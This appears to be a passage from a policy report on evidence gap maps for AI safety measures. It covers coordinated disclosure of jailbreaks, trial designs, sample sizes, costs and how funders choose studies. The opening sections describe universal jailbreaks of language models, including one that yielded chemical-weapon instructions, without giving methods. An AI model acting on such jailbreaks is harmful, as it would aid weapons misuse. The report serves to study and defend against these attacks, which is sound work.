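*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares security flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws began sooner and reached more of the target systems. According to a Temple University course summary, apparently of the same study, the total volume of attacks did not change. These results are less favourable to publication than the honeypot data, but the studies made different comparisons. Attacks can fall after publication and still be more widespread than they would have been under limited disclosure.

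Publishing findings after a repair may be easier to justify for AI models that run on a developer's own servers. The developer can update the model for everyone at once, so $\theta$ jumps from 0 to 1 without any action by users. Attackers also get no patch to study. But attackers can keep an old copy of an open-weight model, so publishing a jailbreak helps them even if the developer later releases a repaired version. A repair may also achieve less than a software patch if it blocks one jailbreak but leaves similar ones open.

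### Proposals for jailbreak disclosure

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue for better disclosure of jailbreaks, but they cite no study that compares disclosed with undisclosed findings for language models. Their essay is not a systematic search, so this gap is only weak evidence about whether such a study has appeared since 2025. The cell for disclosure in an evidence map should stay blank until someone has searched systematically. The 2026 study of red-teaming instructions doesn't belong in that cell, because it varied how the testers looked for faults and not what happened to the findings.

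Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. In August 2026, they found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. To report jailbreaks related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, a researcher had to be accepted into a reward programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks it had already fixed. Neither company's agreement clearly allowed researchers to warn another developer whose model had the same weakness.

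Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any programmes they had for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence that a universal jailbreak produced instructions for a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated reply.

Anthropic had also opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Researchers did not have to sign a non-disclosure agreement and could publish once they had agreed on the timing with the company. If Anthropic published repair times for both channels, outsiders could roughly compare confidential and open reporting, although weapons and cyber jailbreaks may differ in how hard they are to fix.

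Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that agreements should keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. Researchers should also be free to alert governments and other affected developers. Developers would publish the criteria they use to grade jailbreaks and ideally allow independent appeals, since they have a commercial reason to understate how severe a jailbreak is.

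In the longer term, they want an independent clearing house modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It would notify all affected developers at the same time, agree with them how long to keep the flaw secret while they fix it, and then publish figures on the number and severity of jailbreaks and how long each developer took to fix them. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released an early version of part of this system, a tool called FLARE-AI that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. Its success depends on whether developers take part.

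Keeping a finding private for a limited period before publishing it partly answers the objection that disclosure gives attackers a guide. Suppose 20 attackers know a jailbreak while it is private and 500 know it once it is public. If the report stays private with no deadline, the developer takes 60 days to fix the jailbreak, which allows 1,200 attacker-days of use. Immediate publication shortens the repair to 10 days but allows 5,000 attacker-days. A private report with a 30-day deadline, which the developer meets, allows 600. In this example, immediate publication would be better than secrecy without a deadline only if the developer fixed the jailbreak in less than 2.4 days. An earlier theoretical study of software flaws, which Arora and colleagues summarise, also concluded that neither secrecy nor immediate disclosure was the best policy.

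The deadline has to be credible, but missing it should not automatically make the full jailbreak public. If it did, attackers would need little more than a day to cancel out the benefit of having a deadline. A clearing house could announce that the developer had missed the deadline but withhold the method, which would keep most of the pressure on the developer and give attackers much less help. For an open-weight model, it might have to withhold the method permanently.

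Secrecy also protects less if attackers can easily find jailbreaks themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. When so many jailbreaks exist, a developer could fix every reported one within a day and still have a model that is easy to break. The clearing house should therefore also measure how long new testers, given the same instructions each time, take to find another jailbreak.

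## Which gaps can a controlled study fill, and at what cost?

Some safety measures, such as staged release and disclosure, are hard to test, so more research money won't fill every blank cell in an evidence map. Whether a controlled study can fill a cell depends as much on the outcome as on the safety measure. Researchers can test in an afternoon whether a filter blocks questions about making a weapon, but they can't run a trial that counts how many people such weapons kill with and without the filter.

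### Three groups of gaps

| Group | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testable now | The outcome is common, somebody controls who gets the measure, and any harm to people without it is minor or reversible | Does a confirmation step reduce the number of files that AI agents delete by mistake? |
| Testable only by surrogate outcome | The harm is too rare, slow or dangerous to wait for, but researchers can safely measure a step on the way to it | Does a filter on dangerous biology questions stop novices from completing a harmless laboratory task? |
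| Not testable responsibly | A comparison would expose people to severe or irreversible harm, and no safe surrogate is close enough to settle the question | Does keeping a dangerous model's weights secret save lives? |

A company could test the confirmation step next week because it decides which accounts get the step, mistaken deletions are presumably common enough to count, and the company can restore the files from a backup. Without backups, the same trial would be much harder to justify, so a gap can move from one group to another when circumstances change.

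Testing the biology filter by waiting for real attacks would be dangerous and probably futile. A safer alternative would be to add a group with the filter to the novice biology trial. Hong and colleagues had participants work with a low-risk virus in a biosafety laboratory and use the unguarded models only on the study's laptops during its sessions. The result would apply to real weapons only if people who fail at the harmless task would also fail at the dangerous one.

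A controlled trial of keeping model weights secret would require publishing the weights of a dangerous model. Anyone could then download them, so there would be no comparison group without access, and nobody could undo the release. Simulated attacks and leaks of weaker models provide some evidence, but they have the same limited external validity that Uuk and colleagues noted for loss of control.

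People can disagree about whether a controlled study could fill a particular gap. One of the biology trial's researchers argues in a METR post (2026) that trials could study whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons. The researcher acknowledges that such trials would be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit, success at novel research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer oversight. A test of a safeguard against such teams would face the same difficulties.

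### Designs for organisational measures

Many organisational measures apply to a whole team or company, so researchers can't assign them one person at a time. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026) describes this problem in surgery, where the comparison is unreliable if the same surgeon works both with and without an AI system. It recommends randomising surgeons or hospitals instead of patients. A new procedure for reviewing AI-written code has the same problem, since engineers on one team would soon tell each other what the reviewers look for.

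In a stepped-wedge trial, every group eventually gets the measure, but in random order. Suppose a developer wants 12 business customers to require human approval before AI agents make payments. It draws lots and adds two companies a month. After three months, it can compare the six companies that have the rule with the six that don't. It can also compare each company's figures from before and after the rule took effect there. *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (2026) proposes this design for schools that can't use an ordinary randomised trial, partly because people are more likely to see the stepped-wedge design as fair.

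The design relies on some strong assumptions. *Randomization inference for stepped-wedge designs with noncompliance* (2025) analyses a trial in which 11 hospitals began ordering palliative care by default at randomly chosen times. The main analysis assumes that one hospital's change doesn't affect patients at another, and that the effect doesn't depend on how long a hospital has had the new default. Both assumptions would be doubtful for payments by AI agents. Fraudsters who fail at one company may move to another, and staff who have approved hundreds of harmless payment requests may stop reading them.

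Where the risk is low, a company can withhold a new safeguard from a small random group of users after everyone else has it. For example, an assistant could remind 95% of its users to check citations, and researchers could count the invented citations in documents from both groups. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a study in which Penda, a healthcare provider, randomly chose which clinicians would see warnings from an AI tool. For the others, the tool ran silently and recorded when it would have warned them. This let Penda compare how the two groups handled the cases that triggered a warning, without searching through every consultation.

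Difference-in-differences suits a measure that one company or jurisdiction adopts before another. Suppose one AI developer starts letting researchers publish jailbreaks after a repair, while a second keeps them secret. Independent testers measure how long it takes to break each company's newest model before and after the change. If the time rises from 10 to 30 hours at the first company and from 12 to 20 at the second, the estimated effect is the first increase minus the second, 20 - 8 = 12 hours. But with only two companies, a better filter introduced at the first over the same period would be indistinguishable from an effect of publication. Comparing more companies, or states whose laws start on different dates, makes the estimate less vulnerable to one such coincidence.

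Companies already create some of these comparisons. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. One pointed out that companies often release products in phases anyway, so a comparison would cost little if the companies coordinated with academics. This works if server capacity or geography determines who gets the product first. The paper also includes releases by user tier, but these are less reliable because paying customers may differ from everyone else.

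If everybody gets a measure on the same day, researchers can use an interrupted time series, which compares the figures after that day with the earlier trend extended forward. Suppose a company starts checking the identity of people who use its most capable model. Over the previous 20 weeks, confirmed cases of misuse had fallen by one a week, from 79 to 60. If the check has no effect and cases keep falling at the same rate, the weekly average will be 69.5 for the 20 weeks before the check and 49.5 for the 20 weeks after. A simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute this drop of 20 cases a week to the check. An interrupted time series would correctly show no effect.

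The design still fails if something else changes at the same time as the measure, which is likely when companies replace their models every few months. Using a control group is safer. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a randomised trial of a generative AI tool for staff who handle benefit claims in Colorado. The tool looked good compared with historical figures, and the staff liked it, but the comparison with a control group did not show that it saved time.

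Simulation is useful for studying emergencies, which are rare and should not be caused on purpose. Researchers could simulate the theft of a model's weights for 40 teams of engineers, give half of them a written response plan beforehand, and measure how quickly each team cuts off the thief's access. AI agents can also play some of the roles, as they did in the study of red-team instructions. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested testing a study with agents before people take part, which could reveal badly designed tasks cheaply. Paskov and colleagues advise against replacing people entirely, because agents may behave differently.

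### How many cases a trial needs

The sample-size formula used earlier for the biology trial also shows how many cases a trial needs to detect a fall in bad outcomes. Its factor of 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If a measure halves a rate of 20%, the number of cases needed in each group is

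$$7.85\times\frac{0.16+0.09}{0.10^2}\approx 200$$

If it halves a rate of 1 in 10,000, each group needs about 470,000 cases.

| Rate without the measure | Rate with it | Cases per group | Bad outcomes expected without the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 200 | 39 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 | 47 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 470,000 | 47 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 | 47 million | 47 |

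Rare harms are difficult to study because, as the last column shows, researchers have to observe about 47 bad outcomes in the group without the measure, however rare the outcome is. Half a million conversations may be easy to collect for a popular chatbot, so a trial could well detect a change in a harm that affects one conversation in 10,000. But a trial of a measure against catastrophes would require dozens of catastrophes to happen. Even if the measure prevented 90% of them, about 11 would have to happen in the group without it.

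No trial will measure how much a safeguard reduces rare, severe harm. Researchers can test its effect on earlier, more frequent steps, such as whether simulated attackers get useful answers, and then use other evidence to argue that those steps affect the risk of severe harm. A funder who requires trials that measure deaths would rule out every safeguard against catastrophe, even effective ones.

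Running a safeguard silently in the control group, as Penda did, can make moderately rare harms cheaper to study. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 leads to harm, and a filter flags 1 in 500, including all the harmful ones. If nothing blocks the flagged conversations, 5% of them lead to harm. To detect a halving of that rate, researchers need to investigate about 900 flagged conversations per group. Finding those takes about 450,000 conversations per group, but a computer can do the screening. The trial will miss any harmful conversations that the filter doesn't flag.

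Several things can make the required number larger. People in the same team tend to resemble each other, so randomising whole teams provides less information than randomising the same number of individuals. With $m$ people in each team and a correlation of $\rho$ between teammates' outcomes, the sample has to grow by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Randomising whole teams of 50 instead of individuals multiplies the required sample size by 3.45 if outcomes within a team have a correlation of 0.05. A trial that needed 200 individuals per group would then need about 690 people, or 14 teams, per group. Few AI developers have 28 comparable teams, so many trials of organisational measures would have to involve several companies.

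*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for novel claims, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. Detecting a drop in the failure rate from 20% to 10% would then take about 330 people per group instead of about 200. The paper adds that repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the original ones. If a pilot suggests that a measure reduces failures from 20% to 10% but the true reduction is only to 15%, a trial needs about 900 people per group.

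Existing uplift studies are far smaller. The studies Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. A trial of that size can reliably detect a fall from 50% to 25%, but not one from 20% to 10%. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists laboratory studies with 8 and 10 participants.

Such small studies can still be worthwhile if nobody treats their results as estimates of an effect. In the pilot experiment *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), researchers also recorded how participants used the AI system, the internet and the equipment, and how they interacted with one another. Watching ten people use a safeguard could reveal that they all dismiss its warning without reading it, and the developer could fix that before paying for a large trial.

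### What the biology trial cost

The novice biology trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR. A team of four spent more than a year on it, including the time to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethics approval and recruit participants. Four new frontier models launched while the trial was running. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so they can't run a trial like this for each one.

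METR proposes continuing to test every model on benchmarks and running trials about every six months to check whether the benchmarks are still a good guide. If decision-makers needed continuous evidence, researchers could keep recruiting new participants as new models came out. Given how long the first trial took, a six-month schedule would need several teams or much faster preparation. METR expects preparation to be quicker now that researchers have done it once.

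The post argues that finding staff, especially people who can run complicated operations well, is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost about as much as leading biology benchmarks, which METR puts at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model, but this is less of an advantage because models beat most of these benchmarks within months.

The post also encourages readers to apply for jobs at Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial, so its author had some interest in emphasising recruitment. But staff shortages limit evaluation elsewhere too. Ho and colleagues report that the US Treasury has more than 100,000 employees and fewer than five full-time staff dedicated to evaluation. The shortage there is linked to funding, because the Treasury had asked for money for a central evidence team and had not received it.

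Money may also matter more for trials of safeguards, because a group with a safeguard needs its own participants, laboratory time and supplies. METR's point that adding another model is simple applies when the same participants can use it. The biology trial cost about $12,400 per participant. At that average, a trial with two groups of 200 people would cost about $5 million, although the actual cost would be lower because many costs are fixed.

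The trial's results changed some forecasters' estimates of the risk of a large disease outbreak caused by people. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that, after learning the results, 26 of 65 forecasters lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### When withholding a safeguard is acceptable

Medical researchers can usually justify a control group when experts are truly unsure whether the treatment helps. Many AI safeguards meet this condition. A filter can refuse legitimate questions, and a warning can make people reject good advice, so users without these safeguards may be no worse off. A trial can also be justified when a company has not yet introduced a safeguard, because it gives half the users something that nobody had before. This second argument doesn't work if the company was ready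 to protect everyone immediately, because the trial delays protection for the other half.

The sample-size calculation gives a rough estimate of how many bad outcomes result from withholding a safeguard that works. In a trial of a measure that halves a rare harm, about 47 bad outcomes occur in the group without it and about 24 in the group with it, so withholding the measure allows around 23 that it would have prevented. That number is about the same however rare the harm is. The trial is easy to defend if each outcome is a $50 fraud that the company refunds, for a total of about $1,150, but no ethics board should approve it if each outcome is a death.

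A trial of an AI safeguard may put people outside the trial at risk. Patients in a drug trial bear most of the risk themselves and can refuse to take part, but when a company withholds a filter against scam emails, the emails reach strangers who were never asked. Ho and colleagues observe that large technology firms rarely change even the colour of a button without an experiment. These firms therefore have the tools to test safeguards, but that doesn't justify exposing outsiders to fraud.

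Researchers can reduce the risk by keeping all existing safeguards in place and withholding only a new one, so that nobody gets less protection than before. They can also agree in advance to stop if harm in one group passes a limit. A company running a silent filter may learn of a dangerous request that it has not blocked. It should then step in, and record that the request would otherwise have got through so that its intervention doesn't distort the comparison.

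How long people can wait for evidence also depends on whether a release can be undone. METR's schedule of two trials a year relies on developers being able to strengthen a model's safeguards after release if a trial reveals a problem. METR acknowledges that its proposal doesn't work when a release is irreversible or when the danger between trials is too high. Open-weight models can't be recalled once released, so researchers have to test them beforehand.

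### Results that expire with the model

Even a well-run trial can be out of date by the time it is published. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats a single study as evidence about only one configuration of model, task and users. The model can also change during a study. A cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model refused many more requests after an update and that the earlier version was no longer available. If such an update reaches one group before the other, the comparison between them is no longer fair.

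Developers could prevent this by guaranteeing researchers access to a fixed version for the length of a study. That keeps the comparison fair, but the result still applies to an ageing model. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) suggests a partial remedy. When a new medical model gives the same output as an old one for a patient in an earlier trial, researchers can reuse that patient's data under certain conditions and recruit fewer new patients. Similarly, if a new version of a content filter agrees with the old one on 90% of requests, researchers could concentrate on the remaining 10%. But attackers study a model to find its weaknesses, so old data on them would become outdated sooner than data on patients.

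These problems may mainly affect technical safeguards. The effect of a deadline for repairs, a second reviewer or a duty to report incidents depends largely on people and incentives, which change more slowly than models. If so, $5 million could be better spent on a trial of a review procedure than on a trial of a filter that its developer will soon replace.

The reply is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak and indirect. Ho and colleagues describe a law the US Congress passed in 2010 to make federal managers use performance data more, and report that later surveys found little change. Organisations evidently can be slow to change their habits, but this does not establish that a safety procedure would keep its effect as the AI systems around it improved. For example, a reviewer who catches obvious errors in AI-written code today might miss subtler errors in code written by next year's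 systems.

However, the study of red-team instructions showed that the effect of the instructions an organisation chooses can depend on the model. People's habits also change quickly. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that the same participants would perform differently six months later because they would be more familiar with language models.

A trial could test whether a review procedure's effect is likely to last as models change. It would randomly assign some teams to use the procedure and others not to, then randomly assign half of each group to an older model and half to a newer one. If the procedure reduced errors about equally with both models, its effect would be more likely to last. Such a trial is expensive because it must compare the procedure's effects with the two models. If the difference between those effects is as large as the average effect, detecting it takes about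 four times as many people as detecting the average effect.

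## How should funders choose which gaps to fill?

A study is worth funding when its result could change what somebody does. An empty cell may concern an effect that no decision depends on. For example, the EU's AI Act already requires labels on some AI-generated content. A trial comparing labels with no labels would therefore change little there for now, but a trial of different wordings could change which labels companies choose.

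### What a study is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from making a decision after a study instead of before it. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $10 million and prevents $20 million of losses if it works, and none if it doesn't. The company thinks the safeguard has a 40% chance of working. Installing it without a study would lose an expected $2 million (0.4 × $20 million − $10 million), so the company doesn't install it and neither gains nor loses.

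Now suppose a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the safeguard works. The chance of a favourable result is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, and the company installs the safeguard only in that case. The chance that the result is favourable and the safeguard really works is 0.32. In millions of dollars, the expected value with the study is

$$0.32\times20-0.44\times10=2.0$$

Without the study it was zero, so $2.0 million is the most the study is worth paying for.

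If the company instead starts out 95% sure that the safeguard works, an unfavourable result would lower the chance only to 83%, which is still above the 50% needed to justify installing it. The company would install the safeguard whatever the study found, so the study is worth nothing, even though the cell in the gap map is just as empty.

| Chance that the safeguard works | Decision without a study | Value of the study |
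|---|---|---|
| 10% | Leave it out | 0 |
| 40% | Leave it out | $2.0 million |
| 50% | Either | $3.0 million |
| 60% | Install it | $2.0 million |
| 95% | Install it | 0 |

In this example, a study can change the decision only if its accuracy is higher than the company's confidence in its current choice. A developer who is 95% sure that a safeguard works and a regulator who is 90% sure that it doesn't would both ignore a study with 80% accuracy. To persuade whichever of them is wrong, a funder would need a study that is right more than 95% of the time.

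The $2.0 million also depends on the company acting on the result. If there is only a one in four chance that it will, the study is worth $0.5 million. A funder should therefore ask the company in advance which result would change its decision. If the costs and benefits fall evenly over three years and the study takes one year, the delay reduces the $2.0 million to about $1.3 million.

Other companies' decisions can add far more to a study's value than these adjustments take away. If a study is worth $2 million to each of ten companies that face the same choice and would trust the result, it is worth $20 million in total. But no single company would pay more than $2 million for it, so if the study costs $5 million, it would need a joint fund or an outside funder. This is a strong reason for governments and charities to pay for studies that companies could afford but won't commission.

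The inputs to such a calculation are guesses, so the result is only a rough estimate. It still helps funders sort proposals, because applicants have to name a decision, who makes it and what result would change it. *The Global Evidence Mapping Initiative*, which describes a project that mapped research on brain and spinal cord injuries, also recommends starting with the questions. Patients, carers, clinicians, researchers and policymakers helped develop and rank them, and funders can use the ranked list even before anyone looks for studies. For AI safety, a funder could ask the people who approve releases, write regulations or buy AI agents which choices they are unsure about.

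Sometimes it is best to leave an empty cell unfilled. White and colleagues point out that an organisation without evidence for its programme can switch to a programme that has evidence instead of paying for a study.

### What development funders did with gap maps

Funders of international development have used gap maps for more than a decade. *3ie evidence gap maps* (Snilstveit, Bhatia and colleagues, 2017) describes how 3ie, which funds and collects studies, uses maps to choose themes for its grants. One map showed little evidence on how to increase farmers' demand for crop insurance, and 3ie then funded 14 studies on the subject with money from the UK government.

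Another map showed that evaluations of farming and forestry programmes typically measured effects on either the environment or people's welfare. Decision-makers needed studies that measured both, because a programme can help one and harm the other. Counting the studies in each cell would not reveal this gap, since both columns could be full. Research on AI filters could have the same gap if some studies measured how many dangerous requests a filter blocks and others measured how many legitimate requests it refuses.

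*The strategic use of evidence and gap maps to build evidence architecture* (White, 2021) lists nine maps and their uses. Four of the maps informed decisions about funding new studies. IMMANA, a research programme on agriculture and nutrition, required applicants to justify their proposed studies by referring to its map.

Porticus, a foundation, compared its child-protection grants with a map of 84 papers. Some grants were in areas with evidence and others in areas with very little. Most of the studies came from high-income countries, whereas Porticus works mainly in poorer ones. It then commissioned an evaluation in African countries of a programme whose evidence all came from the United States. A funder who looked only for empty cells on the map would have missed this gap, because the programme already had plenty of studies.

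These accounts show that funders used the maps, but not that the maps led to better choices. None of them compares funders who had a map with funders who did not. 3ie, for example, might have funded the insurance studies without one. The accounts also come from people with a stake in the method, since 3ie produces maps and White was head of the Campbell Collaboration, which also produces them. Mapmakers can also benefit from the gaps they find. A research centre that co-wrote a map of disability programmes later won a UK government contract to produce evidence on disability. The centre may have won the contract entirely because of its expertise, but a funder should still ask somebody else to check a gap that the mapmaker hopes to fill.

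Publishing a list of priorities doesn't guarantee that they will be funded. Bish, Gibson and colleagues, in *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance Children's Cancer Priority Setting Partnership Priorities?*, found a "substantial misalignment" between research grants and those priorities. They suggest repeating the comparison every five years. An AI safety funder could do the same with its own grants, as Porticus did.

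A controlled test of gap maps is feasible. The FCDO, the UK's foreign and development ministry, cites randomised trials in Brazil and Pakistan of ways to get policymakers to use more evidence. *Protocol*, the plan for a systematic review of such methods, describes a map of more than 600 studies in this field. According to *Protocol*, studies typically measure people's capability, motivation and opportunity to use evidence, not whether they use it more. A funder with 100 shortlisted proposals could give a gap map to a random half of its reviewers and compare the two groups' scores. This would cost little and would measure an actual funding decision.

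### What AI safety funders pay for now

The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, one of the largest funds for independent AI safety research. The first round awarded more than £27 million to 60 projects from 8 countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). That is an average of about £450,000 per project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million.

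The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* invited projects "to develop mitigations" for risks from misaligned AI systems, which don't act as their developers intend. The institute received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101 after assessing them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. None of the criteria mentions a controlled comparison, although reviewers may well ask for one when they judge feasibility. The innovation criterion probably favours new safeguards over tests of existing ones. Many of the funded projects are in fields such as mathematics and learning theory, where a control group would often make no sense.

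Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has several programmes. Its AI governance call, *Request for Proposals*, closed in January 2026 and covered research and training to reduce catastrophic risks. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a later call on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in low- and middle-income countries. It excludes projects that mainly build AI tools for health.

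*Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, by the training programme MATS, describes work with the funder's technical team. To choose what to support, staff assess possible projects for importance, neglectedness and tractability, and usually review the literature and consult outsiders before writing part of a call. A gap map could help them judge neglectedness more reliably. But neglectedness alone doesn't justify a study, because the safeguard with a 95% chance of working was just as neglected as the one with a 40% chance.

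Other funders have narrower aims. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* seeks technical research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of advanced AI. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* calls for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* accepts applications all year. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports on a smaller AI Security Institute programme covering misuse and ways to protect critical systems.

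| Programme | Total | Typical grant |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | Over £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million |
| AI Security Institute Challenge Fund | £5 million | Up to £200,000 |
| Coefficient Giving, health and wellbeing | $10–30 million | No figure found |
| Schmidt Sciences | No figure found | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to over $5 million |
| Astralis Foundation | About $10 million | $100,000 to $2 million |
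| Foresight Institute | $4.5–5.5 million a year | $10,000 to over $300,000 |

The public summaries of these calls mostly cover topics and amounts, so it's unclear whether the full guidance asks for a control. But the size of the grants limits what applicants can propose. The novice biology trial cost $1.9 million (about £1.5 million), more than the Alignment Project gives to any one project. A similar trial of a safeguard could cost around $5 million, which only Schmidt Sciences' larger grants in the table would clearly cover. Tests on copies of a small model fit easily within all these limits, which is another reason to expect the first outcome column to fill before the others.

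### Trials that involve AI but not safety measures

Researchers already run many randomised trials that involve AI. *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), a note from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, counts 739 such trials among 10,214 registered since 2019 in two economics registries. The share has risen from about one in thirty to almost one in five in less than four years. Anthropic has also committed $200 million to large randomised trials of pilots and programmes, though not all of them will involve AI.

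More than half of the AI trials study behaviour, education or labour, and AI safety is not one of the leading topics. The trials mostly measure what people achieve with AI, such as whether a tutoring system improves test scores. CGD identified them by searching their descriptions for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot", so the count may include some in which AI plays a minor part. It also leaves out medical registries. The count doesn't show how many of the trials test a safety measure, but reading the 739 registry entries would, and that is much less work than screening records for a full gap map.

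A funder could also pay to test a safeguard within a trial that is already planned. Suppose a trial will compare 500 pupils who have an AI tutor with 500 who don't. Another 500 could use the same tutor with a step that makes them attempt each problem before they see the answer. The original researchers would still have their comparison, and the funder would learn what the safeguard adds without recruiting schools or designing tests from scratch. The funder would mainly need to find trials before they start, which the registries make possible.

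The planned AI trials last 11.3 months on average, long enough for leading developers to release more than three generations of models. To make the results more useful, CGD suggests that trials include a version of the programme that would be practical on a large scale, such as one with a cheaper model. For a safeguard, this would mean testing both the best available filter and one a small company could afford.

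### Conditions to attach to the money

Funders can use grant terms to make each study more useful. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the fund pays grantees monthly in arrears, and only after they report on milestones. Those milestones could include registering a study or depositing its data.

**Shared outcome measures** would let reviewers combine results. Snilstveit and colleagues observe that studies are hard to synthesise when researchers measure the same thing in different ways. A funder could require every grantee studying filters to report two figures: the share of simulated attackers who succeed before the developer suspends them, and the share of legitimate requests the filter refuses. Grantees could also report other measures.

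Registering studies would reveal which ones never produced a result. Economists already register trials, and CGD proposes that they also record failed pilots and any results they have before the paper is ready, with prizes to encourage reporting. Knowing that a pilot of a safeguard failed could save the next team a year, but academic journals rarely have a reason to publish failed pilots.

Funding for replication is necessary because researchers get little credit for repeating a study. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. With such a small sample, the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28%, and only one person coded the papers. Because Navaie had registered a plan for at least 30 papers and two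 coders, readers can see how far this pilot falls short.

Funders can also use the value of information to decide whether a replication is worth its cost. In the example where the safeguard starts with a 40% chance of working, a favourable first study raises that chance to 73%. A second, independent study of the same quality is then worth about $0.7 million, because it could still stop the company from installing a safeguard that doesn't work. After an unfavourable first study, the chance is only 14% and a second study is worth nothing. Funders with limited money should therefore usually pay to replicate favourable results that somebody is about to act on.

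**Access agreements** with developers matter most for comparisons that outsiders can't run. An agreement could give researchers the same model with and without a safeguard, keep that version available until the study ends, and let them publish whatever they find. The official notice, *The Alignment Project*, lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the project's backers, and OpenAI and Microsoft have since joined them, so the AI Security Institute is well placed to ask for such terms. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports OpenAI's assurance that its money won't influence which projects are selected. For many researchers, access to OpenAI's models would be at least as valuable as the money.

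**Reporting standards** would help readers judge what a study can support. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, should require papers to list every claim that an advanced model is safe enough or that its safeguards are adequate, along with the materials needed to check it. For example, if a safeguard is supposed to make a model 80% less toxic than the original, those materials include the original model.

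A developer could make a claim at full strength if the supporting materials are public, and a qualified claim if only a confidential panel or approved auditors can inspect them. If nobody outside can inspect them, the claim could appear as background but could not be used to justify a release. This is a sensible compromise for biology and cybersecurity, where publishing the test questions might help attackers.

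Navaie's proposal is broader and addresses journals, funders and laboratories. It has eight principles, including registration, full reporting of failures and independent verification, and its requirements become stricter as the stakes rise. Researchers doing exploratory work would mainly have to label their conjectures, while those claiming that a method reduces catastrophic risk would need an independent replication or a serious attempt to refute the claim. Researchers who withhold material would have to record why and set a date or condition for reconsidering. In a trial of the scoring system on eight papers, agreement was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. This shows people can apply the rules consistently, but the trial doesn't show whether the rules improve research.

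A funder can set terms for every grantee, wherever the results appear, while a conference can enforce its rules only on the papers submitted to it, which leaves out most system cards. Both proposals mainly concern whether outsiders can check a claim, but a before-and-after figure can be reproducible without showing that the safeguard caused the change. Funders should therefore also require grantees to state what they compared the safeguard with and whether they measured outputs, behaviour or harm.

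### Does a map favour what is easy to measure?

Critics could object that gap maps draw money towards studies that are easy to run. A mathematical proof about how AI systems learn would not fill any cell in a map of controlled studies, and researchers could not responsibly fill some of the cells for the most severe harms. A funder who judged success by the number of filled cells would neglect both theoretical work and those harms, and low-cost automated research would make that number easy to inflate.

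One reply is that funders should rank studies by their value, which can be high even when measurement is poor. Suppose a safety measure costs $400 million and has a 40% chance of working, in which case it would prevent a $1 billion loss. Without a study, the expected gain is zero. A study that uses a surrogate outcome and is right only 60% of the time would raise the expected gain to $48 million, 24 times the value of the more accurate study in the first example.

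This reply works only in part. If the measure cost $10 million, the company should adopt it immediately and the study would be worth nothing. The result also depends on the surrogate being right 60% of the time. At 50% the surrogate would be worthless, and nobody can directly check its accuracy for a harm that has never happened. The argument does show that a funder shouldn't reject a study of severe risk merely because its outcome is crude.

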